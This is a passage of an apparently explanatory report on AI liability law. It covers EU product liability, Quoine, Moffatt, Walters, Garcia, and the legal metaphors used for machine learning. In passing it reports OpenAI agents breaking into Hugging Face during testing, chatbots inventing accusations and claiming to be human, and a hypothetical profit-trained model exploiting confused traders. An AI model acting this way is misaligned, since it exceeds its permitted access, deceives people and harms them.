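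In either version, the company could try the *development risk* defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The defect here is the mower's tendency to overlook children. An ordinary test with pictures of children would reveal it, so Matthias's argument about unpredictability doesn't support the defence, even though nobody could have predicted this particular accident. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

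### What depends on continued learning

The provisions on software, updates and proof decide both cases, and they would work equally well if no product learned after its sale. The words about learning remove an excuse that most companies couldn't truthfully have made, because their models' weights stay fixed between releases. The AI Act likewise covers AI systems whether or not they adapt after deployment.

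If the mower adjusted its own weights in the garden, the manufacturer would normally still be liable, but the evidence would be worse. The weights that failed would exist only in that mower, nobody would have tested them, and they might have changed again since the accident. A careful manufacturer would make the mower save a copy of its weights every night.

Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. But if an AI system's continued learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product and the ten years start again. An update can have the same effect, so this rule does not depend on continued learning either.

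The hardest case is a product that learns with no connection to its maker, such as one of Matthias's lifts with a controller that the company can't update. If the lift injures someone, the defect may have arisen after the sale and outside the manufacturer's control, which may revive the old defence. The claimant could answer that the real defect was a learning procedure without safe limits, which was present from the start. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports that answer, though recitals don't bind courts as articles do.

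### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on somebody's fault. These include claims against a company that uses an AI system, and claims for losses that product liability doesn't cover, such as those of a job applicant whom a recruiting program unlawfully rejects. The Commission argued that AI systems are complex, opaque and autonomous, so a victim may be unable to show how somebody's carelessness led to a particular output. Autonomy matters in this argument because the system comes between the careless person and the harm, which makes the link between them harder to prove whether or not the system's weights ever change.

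The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For example, if an employer had ignored the supplier's instructions to check the program's rejections, a rejected applicant would have had to prove the neglect and the loss, but not to trace the link between the neglect and the rejection through the program's weights.

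In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Neither reason contradicts the Commission's account of how AI systems work. The new product liability rules removed part of the need for the proposal by making it easier to prove claims against manufacturers, but they do nothing for the job applicant.

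Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, when Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission stood by the withdrawal.

Supporters of a new law were thinking of accidents like the one in the summer of 2026, when, as Stanciuc recounts, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) describes incidents during testing, before any commercial release, as a main reason for the renewed debate. The product liability directive would seldom help in such cases, because a company that has neither sold a product nor put it into service has a complete defence, and a business can't claim for damage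 it suffers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, therefore wants a law that also covers testing and development.

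## Who answers for an output nobody chose? Trading programs and chatbots in court

Under the EU's new directive, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to show what anyone at the company knew. But much of the law on contracts and carelessness depends on what somebody knew or should have expected, so when software produces an output that no person chose, judges have to decide whose knowledge counts.

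### Robots that do as they are told

American courts were dealing with robots long before chatbots. Ryan Calo's *Robots in American Law* (2016) presents nine case studies from half a century of disputes. In a customs dispute, the tariff depended on whether a robot represents something "animate". In a tax dispute, a state charged venues that put on performances, so the judges had to decide whether robots can "perform". Another court considered whether salvors can take possession of a sunken ship by sending down a submarine with nobody aboard. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, read hundreds of cases with his research assistants. He explained in Slate's *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* (2016) that the robot was incidental in many of them. According to Vice's *Artificial intelligence and the law*, one judge ordered the destruction of Walter Ego, a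 robot entertainer that looked suspiciously like a competitor's robot, Rodney.

Calo found that judges tend to picture a robot as a machine that can act only as exactly directed. According to the summary in University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, "If this view were ever true, it no longer is." Judges also use "robot" as a reproach, for instance when they insist that they need not be robots in court. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo argues that judges will have to revisit the idea that robots lack discretion.

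The judges' description fits software that follows rules a programmer wrote, which covers most of the machines that came before the courts in those years, but not software whose behaviour comes from training. A Singapore case about rule-following software shows how much a court can conclude from the description when it is accurate.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and couldn't run if there were too few, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency. By April 2017 that was about 250 times the market rate.

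The facts are in Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine itself accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed its orders. The program stopped, and over six days the list of orders thinned out. The exchange's software then treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and began buying ether for them at the best price on offer. Before long the best offer was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether:

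at the market rate: 309.25 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoins

at the fallback price: 309.25 × 10 ≈ 3,092 bitcoins

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. A contract doesn't bind someone who was mistaken about a basic term if the other side knew of the mistake. Under a more flexible rule, it can be enough that the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened.

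Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract. They held that there had been no mistake about a term, since both programs had worked as designed. The customers had only assumed, wrongly, that the exchange would function. The majority then asked what B2C2 would have had to know if there had been such a mistake. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the judges reasoned back from the output to its programmer, Boonen, and looked at what he knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place.

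The majority wrote that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so Boonen didn't need to have foreseen this particular failure. It would have been enough if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and had set out to exploit that. The evidence suggested otherwise. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against the unexpected. He would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to anticipate these trades.

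Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the majority's test was practically impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to foresee the very trades in dispute or know that every trade at that price must be an error. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen in effect answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades. The majority objected that the traders had agreed to be bound by whatever their programs did within the programmed limits, and had not negotiated a right to review the result.

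The five judges agreed about how the software worked, so a better description of the technology would not have settled their disagreement about who should bear the risk of leaving it to run unattended.

### A test built for written rules

The majority's test works because Boonen had typed the number 10 and could explain why, but nobody types in the outputs of a trained model. The trial judge in *Quoine* had limited his ruling to deterministic programs. He expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence, where a computer might be said "to have a mind of its own".

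Determinism is a poor place to draw that line because, as with image generators, a person may be able to repeat an output without being able to predict it. The appeal judges treated a program that repeats its outputs as one that can't develop its own responses, but a language model run without random sampling repeats text that its developer never foresaw. Conversely, a programmer who types in ten prices and has the program choose among them at random knows every price it can offer. The majority's test depends on whether a person specified the outputs, which has little to do with randomness.

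The programmer of a trained model is also hard to identify. The developer's staff, a business customer who wrote the standing instructions, and the user who typed the request all influenced the output, and perhaps none of them knows enough to satisfy the test.

A court could adapt the test by asking what the company knew about how often its chatbot would cause mistakes. Suppose a retailer tries out its sales chatbot in 10,000 simulated negotiations and finds that it misstates the price in 40. The retailer then knows that about 0.4% of its deals will involve a customer who is mistaken about the price, and the majority was willing to count knowledge of a type of mistake.

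Intention is a bigger obstacle. If a developer trains a trading model by rewarding profit, training will strengthen any tactic that makes money, including offers that only confused people accept. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, just as nobody at Cursor wanted a coding assistant that dodged risky edits. On the majority's wording, the company would have no intent to exploit anyone, so it would keep the money.

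Mance's approach avoids this problem because it depends only on the price and the state of the market. If an AI agent asked to book a hotel agreed to pay $9,000 for a $90 room, anyone who looked at the booking would recognise the error, so a judge who followed Mance might cancel it. If the agent agreed to pay $130, neither approach would help the customer, who would probably have to pay, just as if a careless human assistant had made the booking.

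The majority also relied on an English case from 2007, in which insurers were bound by policies that their software had issued without their knowledge. Those insurers had set the criteria in advance, whereas people who tell an agent to find "somewhere nice" have set hardly any. A spending limit would protect them better than either theory of mistake. Mance's approach also helps only where a court can undo a bargain, so it doesn't help someone whom a chatbot has misinformed, defamed or harmed.

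### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

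Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his, though people often repeat it as the airline's own theory. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was liable even though the chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

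Rivers didn't need to find out how the chatbot worked. An airline's chatbot in 2022 may well have returned answers that an employee had written, in which case somebody did choose the words. Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Describing the chatbot as part of a website identifies whose business it serves, and the description applies to both written and trained software. It also avoids the puzzle in *Quoine*, because Rivers had to decide whether the airline had been careful and didn't have to reconstruct a programmer's thoughts.

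### Warnings in Georgia

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a false accusation in a ChatGPT answer. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The answer described Walters as having defrauded the group and embezzled its funds, but he had nothing to do with the case. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

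Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the ruling against Walters: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damage. Riehl had received more than general disclaimers. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period in which the group had filed it.

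The ruling on fault matters more for other cases. Walters argued, the ABA Journal reports, that a prudent person would not have released such a system at all. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the claim weak but criticised her reasoning. He warned that comparing a company with industry standards raises expensive factual questions about what the industry is and whether its standards are good enough.

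In its terms of use, OpenAI attributed possible errors to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). This explanation is only partly right, because a model can invent an accusation without any random sampling. Training rewards probable text, and a probable summary of a lawsuit includes an accusation, whether or not the model has received the document.

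The warnings could also count against OpenAI, because they show that it foresaw false statements about real people. They helped OpenAI here because Riehl had read them. But someone who repeats a chatbot's accusation to an employer may leave out the warnings, and the person accused never had the chance to read them.

### Design and content in Florida

Two days after Cason's ruling, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go forward. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months talking to chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose "Characters" imitate fictional and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true at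 that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish what the app did.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited a 2024 case about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to a language model to remove hateful posts.

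The absence of a human author therefore counted against the company, though a defendant would normally raise it as an excuse. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling is mistaken. The two sides could agree on every technical fact and still disagree, because readers may have an interest in a text regardless of who or what produced it. Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not itself a person with constitutional rights, citing a 1983 case about a talking cat.

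Whether the app was a product affected Garcia's claim of defective design. American courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from its design, but not for claims that arose from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had alleged that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and presented its Characters as human. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as extending to chatbots what judges had already said about social media.

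The line between design and content is harder to draw for a trained model than for a social network. Character A.I. displayed an ellipsis as if a Character were typing, a feature that a programmer must have added. The Characters also wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insisted that they were real people, but those words came from the same weights and instructions as the rest of the conversation. A judge could still treat them as design by looking at how often they occur. One sentence is content, but if Characters claim to be human in most conversations where a user asks, the company can measure that tendency and train against it.

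On negligence, Conway found it enough that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The founders had earlier built a chatbot at Google, where employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a judge at this stage can't consider what Google did afterwards about those worries. A jury probably won't consider the worries, because midwesterncitizen writes in *When Chatbots Talk* that the case has reportedly settled along with similar suits.

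### Influence without choice

Defendants in these cases can often say truthfully that nobody wrote the output. It does not follow that nobody could have influenced it.

| Case | What nobody chose | What a company did choose | A test that could have exposed the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* | The 13 trades | B2C2's fallback price, and Quoine's rule of buying at the best price on offer | Run the software with an almost empty list of orders |
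| *Moffatt* | Possibly the wording about refunds | To answer questions about fares by chatbot | Ask about every fare rule and compare the answers with the policy |
| *Walters* | The accusation | To let ChatGPT summarise documents it could not open | Request summaries of lawsuits through dead links and count the inventions |
| *Garcia* (as alleged) | Each message | Human mannerisms and no age check | Hold long conversations from accounts that claim to belong to 14-year-olds |

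All four tests were possible with the technology of the time, and none requires reading a model's weights. A company that ran them would still have had to decide what to do with the results. Air Canada could simply have corrected the chatbot, and it told Moffatt that it had noted the issue in order to do so. OpenAI could have trained its model to decline more often, but the model would then have refused some requests that it could have answered well. A judge or jury would decide how many such refusals a careful company should accept, and the answer in *Walters* might have been different if the plaintiff had lost his job because of the accusation.

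The Copyright Office held that Jason Allen's influence wasn't enough to make him an author, but negligence depends only on whether a company could reasonably have made the harm less likely. Somebody can therefore be liable for the damage a text does even if the text has no author.

### What testing cannot find

Some outputs may nevertheless be beyond what a careful developer can foresee. The argument begins with arithmetic. If a failure occurs at a certain rate, and the tests resemble real use, the chance of finding it is:

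chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − rate)^(number of tests)

If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, 200 test questions have a 98% chance of producing at least one error. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000 test conversations, but if the product handles ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times on the first day.

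Testers also look for the kinds of failure they have thought of, so they may miss a model that gives safe advice about medicines in every ordinary test and dangerous advice when someone asks in rhyme. Much of a model's output also depends on what users say in a conversation, which may run for months. In *Garcia* the last messages quoted in the order don't mention death, and a filter that examined each message separately would probably have passed them. Calo has noted that robots may carry out tasks in unexpected ways, which is often why people want them.

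If a claimant could prove foresight by pointing out that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, every harmful output would be foreseeable and negligence would turn into strict liability, as Cason warned. Lawmakers may choose strict liability, as the EU has for defective products, but a judge applying the law of negligence needs a narrower description of the risk. It should be more specific than "it might say something wrong" but less specific than "it might accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement". For example, "it might invent accusations against a named person when it can't open a document" describes a risk that a developer can expect, test for and reduce.

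On that standard, the unforeseeability argument is weak in all three chatbot cases. It is more convincing when the failure is of a new kind and the company has records of thorough testing, but it weakens once somebody reports the problem. The *Quoine* majority counted what a programmer learned between writing the software and the making of the contract. A company can likewise learn from its chatbot's logs, so after a hundred complaints about the rhyming questions, it could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

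## Where the recurring descriptions came from

Judges and officials took most of the descriptions in these disputes from others. Alsup got the comparison between Claude and a person learning to read from the authors suing Anthropic, and Dyk got the claim that algorithms update over time from Recentive's lawyers. The lawyers in turn relied on words engineers had chosen decades earlier, and on statements companies had made to customers or regulators for their own reasons.

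### The engineers' words

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells, in which a cell either fires or doesn't, depending on the signals it receives. They wanted to explain the brain, and showed that networks of such cells could carry out logic. Engineers later built machines that worked in a similar way and kept the words "neuron" and "network".

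People described the brain as a kind of calculator before they described calculators as a kind of brain. Smit thinks the comparison is hard to notice because people make it in both directions, talking about human memory as if it were computer storage and about computer storage as if it were memory. He also points out that a good comparison explains something unfamiliar through something familiar, and most lawyers know as little about synapses as about weights.

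Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, helped establish the phrase "machine learning" with a 1959 paper about a program that played checkers. He wanted a computer to behave in a way that, in humans or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning", but he didn't claim that the program learned as people do.

Samuel's program did this in two ways. In what he called rote learning, it saved the board positions it had encountered and their scores, and looked them up when the positions recurred. In learning by generalization, it scored a position by multiplying each of its features, such as an advantage in pieces, by a weight, and it adjusted the weights as it played. From the start, engineers used "learning" for both storing data and adjusting weights. A lawyer who argues that a model *learned* a book and therefore didn't *copy* it relies on a distinction that Samuel didn't make.

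One version of Samuel's program, called Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while its opponent, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. So by 1959 a program that used 16 weights at a time could already learn while in use. Matthias and the European Parliament later expected lifts and robots to do the same, but developers of today's large models mostly keep the weights fixed during use, as Beta did, and change them between versions.

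### What companies tell different audiences

Emad Mostaque made his 2022 remark about compression to promote Stable Diffusion, and a higher compression ratio made the product sound more impressive. He also said that the file could recreate *any* of the images, which the earlier calculation of two bytes per image rules out.

Artists who sued Stability AI the next year called its model and others "essentially sophisticated collage tools" that stored the training images as compressed copies. Judge William Orrick, in California, dismissed most of their claims in October 2023 and told them to explain what they meant by compressed copies. Their new complaint quoted Mostaque, and in August 2024 Orrick let the theory go forward, citing the remark as one reason it was plausible. In London in 2025, Stability defended the same family of models by arguing that the weights stored no photographs, which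 Getty accepted.

Other companies chose their words for regulators. Smit quotes comments that Google and OpenAI sent to the US Copyright Office in 2023 for its reports. Google said that the model contains no copy of the training data, only numerical weights. OpenAI called its model a large string of numbers, and also compared it to "a person who has read a book and sets it down". Smit distinguishes two tactics, reducing the model to meaningless numbers and describing it as human, and notes that companies sometimes combine them. The two are hard to reconcile, because a string of numbers can't read a book or set one down. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT with options labelled "think" and "reason".

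Rights holders choose their words just as carefully. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* stresses that developers make perfect copies and analyse them almost instantly. It quotes Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia, who rejects the comparison with an art student studying Velázquez because a machine makes copies, and on a very large scale. Each side describes the whole of training by one stage of it. The rights holders' description is true of the start, when developers copy whole works onto their servers, and the companies' descriptions are mostly true of the end, when the weights hold only faint traces of a typical work.

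A description that suited a company's earlier purpose can also hurt the company later. Examples are Mostaque's boast and Recentive's statement about updating, which Dyk used against Recentive.

### From the parties into the opinions

American judges normally decide a case on the record the parties give them, so many statements in their opinions that look like findings are assumptions. Orrick, Conway and Alsup all had to accept the plaintiffs' version of disputed facts, and Joanna Smith, in London, worked from Getty's concession. People who later cite these opinions for how AI works are likely to leave out that the facts were assumed or conceded.

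Judges and officials also take comparisons from earlier cases about unrelated subjects. When the Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's picture in 2023, it cited a 2011 ruling about a wildflower garden in Chicago. Smit explains that the garden's designer couldn't claim copyright because wind, animals and disease had shaped the garden for years, and that the Office thought Allen similarly lacked control over Midjourney. The comparison captures how much of the picture Allen left to the system. But a Midjourney user can reuse the same random seed, and a gardener has no similar way to repeat a summer's growing conditions.

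The argument that a model is only numbers has a precedent. In 1908 the US Supreme Court accurately described the perforations in a piano roll as unreadable by people, and on that basis held that the roll was not a copy of the music on it. International copyright law gave composers a right over mechanical reproductions that same year, and Congress did so in 1909. Smit uses this history to argue that it shouldn't matter whether people can read a model's weights, and the Munich court held something similar about OpenAI.

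Legislators also inherit descriptions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers developed many of their tools for systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, and that these tools rest on assumptions that don't hold for generative AI. One assumption is that a system has a definite use that officials can evaluate, as in the EU AI Act's reliance on intended purpose.

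### What researchers found in legal and policy writing

Several scholars have examined how lawyers and policymakers write about AI, though most argue from selected examples. In *Playing with the Data*, Lehr and Ohm (2017) divided machine learning into eight steps, from defining the problem and collecting data to training and deploying the model. They complained that legal scholars concentrated on the deployed model and neglected the seven earlier steps, which they called playing with the data.

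The complaint matters because many harms begin before the model is finished. In the recruiting example from the AI Act, the model favoured one college because somebody had chosen to have it predict whom the company used to hire rather than who did the job well. A lawyer who looked only at the finished model would see the preference but not the choice that caused it. The article relies on a reading of the literature rather than a counted sample, and it predates ChatGPT by five years. Copyright lawsuits have since reversed the neglect, because most of them concern data and training.

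Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wrote in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (2024) that lawyers had come to treat training as a single stage, and as the best place to remove bias, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". He cited research suggesting that removing bad data before pre-training could leave a generative model weaker and still biased, and he urged policymakers to concentrate on fine-tuning instead. He listed four ways to shape a model: pre-training, fine-tuning, the user's prompts, and filters. He expected this list to hold for more than one year but less than twenty. It is already incomplete, because the K2 Team shaped its model by merging five sets of weights.

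In the most systematic study, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice, with 98 and then 86 usable responses, and compared the answers with 40 policy documents. They sorted definitions by whether each compared AI with humans or described it as working towards a goal by some standard of correctness.

| | AI researchers | Policy documents |
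|---|---|---|
| Definitions studied | 18 that researchers wrote themselves | Those in 25 of the 40 documents |
| Emphasis | 72% on ideal reasoning or behaviour | 57% on comparison with humans |
| Definitions that use the word "human" | 28% | 62% |

In the second survey, where researchers chose among ready-made definitions, about two thirds again preferred one that didn't compare AI with people. The remaining 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

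Only 18 researchers wrote a definition, so 28% means five people, and the two coders initially agreed on just 56% of those definitions. The sample included only English-language documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title. Part of the gap may come from the type of writing, since people writing for the general public have more reason to explain AI by comparing it to humans than researchers filling in a survey do.

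The study also shows that some of the human comparisons came from companies, whose publications are among its "policy documents". A 2018 Microsoft book described AI as "learning from experience, much as people do", and an industry association said it was inspired by the human mind. Lawmakers who consulted such documents read the industry's descriptions of AI as well as its recommendations.

Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions of AI based on its similarity to humans suited hypothetical future technology better than the systems then in use. That concern is weaker now, because a 2026 chatbot does much of what those definitions describe. They also recommended the OECD's definition, partly because it tied AI to "human-defined objectives". The OECD removed those words in 2023, and the EU later did the same.

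In *AI is Like…*, a report for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from brains, aliens and slaves to electricity and nuclear weapons. He groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what it does to society. Only a minority describe how AI works, such as "pattern-matcher" and "optimization process". He also gives examples from older technology. American judges in the mid-2000s compared search engines with newspaper editorials in censorship cases. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different legal consequences.

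Maas doesn't claim to have found every analogy, and he didn't count how often people use them. He thinks a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable. That is true of the comparison with reading, but calling a model a "collage tool" also makes the factual claim that it stores copies of its training images. He reports that critics of the collage comparison prefer to compare the model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so this comparison fits only if the inspector could redraw a few of the pictures from the measurements.

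In *AI Pirated my Art and Birthed Infringing Works*, law professor Michael Murray argues that "inapt and fundamentally inaccurate metaphors" are driving copyright decisions, and he blames both artists and the Copyright Office. In his view, artists use "theft" and "collage" because those words match the legal idea of infringement, while the Copyright Office treats AI as a human creator. He overstates the Office's position, which is that a picture made by AI alone has no author. He also describes generative AI as a tool that people use, as if that were a neutral statement, though Smit counts "tool" among the metaphors.

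### Influence or decoration

Finding metaphors in an opinion is much easier than showing that they affected the result. A judge may reach a conclusion from the statute and the evidence, then add a metaphor to make the conclusion more persuasive.

Smit makes the most detailed case for influence. He sets out Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* as a short argument:

1. Copyright doesn't restrict learning.
2. Training a model is learning.
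3. So copyright doesn't restrict training a model.

He objects that the second step is true only as a metaphor, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Alsup then reversed the comparison, arguing that if authors could charge for training, they could charge people for remembering what they had read. Smit calls this a "reverse reductio" and finds it elsewhere. The law professor Andres Guadamuz, for instance, wrote that if memorization infringed copyright, people could end up in court for knowing a poem by heart. The argument works only on someone who already accepts that models and people memorize in the same sense.

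Smit applies the same analysis to authorship, where Chinese judges called generative AI a tool and the US Copyright Office denied that it was merely a tool. He concludes that whether the judge accepted the dominant metaphor best explains such contrasts.

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* provide a rough test of whether the comparison with human learning influences rulings, because only Alsup accepted it. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, identifies pirated copies and market harm as points on which the two judges differed. Of these points, Alsup relied on the comparison only for market harm. The best evidence of influence therefore concerns one factor in one ruling, and Alsup also cited a precedent on that factor.

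Smit's evidence on authorship is weaker. He acknowledges that nobody can draw a general line between AI that assists a person and AI that generates by itself, and that in practice lawyers sort systems by how much the user controls the result. But if judges call the software a tool only after deciding that the user had enough control, the label can't explain their decision.

Smit also concedes in a footnote that Alsup may have believed only that machine and human learning are similar enough for the law to treat them alike, not that they are the same. In that case, Smit says, Alsup should have explained why. That criticism is fair, but on this reading the supposed mistake is a disputed analogy with missing reasons, which can be explained without a theory of unconscious influence.

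### What experiments have tested

Close reading can't settle this, since each case has one judge and one set of facts. An experiment could, by giving similar people the same case in different words. Researchers have run several experiments that come near it:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| A 2011 study described by LawAI | Whether a text called crime a beast or a virus | What to do about crime |
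| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | How human the description of an AI system sounded | Their opinions of AI |
| *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* | What mock jurors knew about the liability rule | Who was at fault for harm involving generative AI |
| Kamper and colleagues | Whether an artwork derived from an AI or a human source | Whether it deserved copyright |

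In the crime study, people who read about crime described as a beast were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than those who read about it described as a virus, though most people in both groups recommended it. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2014 and found no effect from the metaphor.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested descriptions of AI itself by asking participants questions before and after they read passages about language models or recommendation systems. The passages were written to resemble what the public normally reads. Human-sounding language had modest immediate effects. Unlike judges, however, the participants had no dispute to decide and heard no lawyer argue the other side.

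*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has a design closer to a trial. Mock jurors assign fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, and the researchers examine whether learning the liability rule changes those assignments. Some of the rules have sharp cut-offs. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is half to blame or more recovers nothing. For a loss of $100,000:

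victim 49% at fault: $100,000 × 0.51 = $51,000

victim 50% at fault: $0

A change of wording that moved jurors' assessments by one percentage point would usually make little difference, but near the cut-off it could leave the victim with no compensation. Small effects in surveys therefore don't rule out large effects in particular cases.

In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak ran two studies, with 235 and 119 people, on whether artworks derived from AI or human sources deserve copyright protection. They compared the sources but did not compare descriptions of machine learning training.

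No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges, jurors or lawyers decide differently on identical facts about training when told that the model "learns" rather than "copies". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry that talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment" may shift blame from the company to the car, but says the effects of such language still need controlled research. The chatbot cases show little sign of this shift, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions as absurd.

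A good experiment would need many participants. Suppose 55% of people would rule for the company after reading "learns" and 45% after reading "copies". For an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, each group would need:

7.84 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 388 people

The two groups total 776 people, more than the number of active federal district judges in the United States, so researchers would have to use lawyers, law students or mock jurors and then argue that judges behave similarly. They would also need a version with both sides' arguments, because judges rarely read only one description.

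### Attempts to correct the record

Lawyers misunderstood "pre-training" at the workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw) in Honolulu in July 2023. The organisers held another workshop in Vienna a year later. Cooper and colleagues proposed a shared glossary, well-made metaphors and regular updates on how companies use the technology. They defended even imperfect metaphors, because finding where a comparison breaks down can be instructive.

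Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the workshop's sponsors, and several of their employees took part. That is a reason for caution, though the results haven't always favoured the sponsors. Cooper and Grimmelmann, two of the organisers, later wrote the essay on memorization that GEMA used against OpenAI and the Munich judges cited.

Corrections also go out of date. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a web page from the same group, explains why training a model isn't like training a dog. A dog trainer moves from easy skills to harder ones, whereas model training typically has no such order and computes the reward by one formula throughout. That describes pre-training well, but the K2 Team first trained its model to predict the next token and later trained it on a checker's score. A lawyer who relied on the page today would therefore misdescribe how developers build current models.

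Outsiders can inform judges directly by filing amicus briefs. In 2020, 83 computer scientists filed one in Google's dispute with Oracle over the Java programming language, to explain how programmers use the kind of code at issue. In the AI training cases, the best-known briefs come from law professors, companies and rights holders, and are mostly about the law. A brief from engineers with no stake in the result could refute a false description, such as the idea that a model looks up its answers in stored documents, but it couldn't settle whether training resembles reading in the way that matters to copyright.

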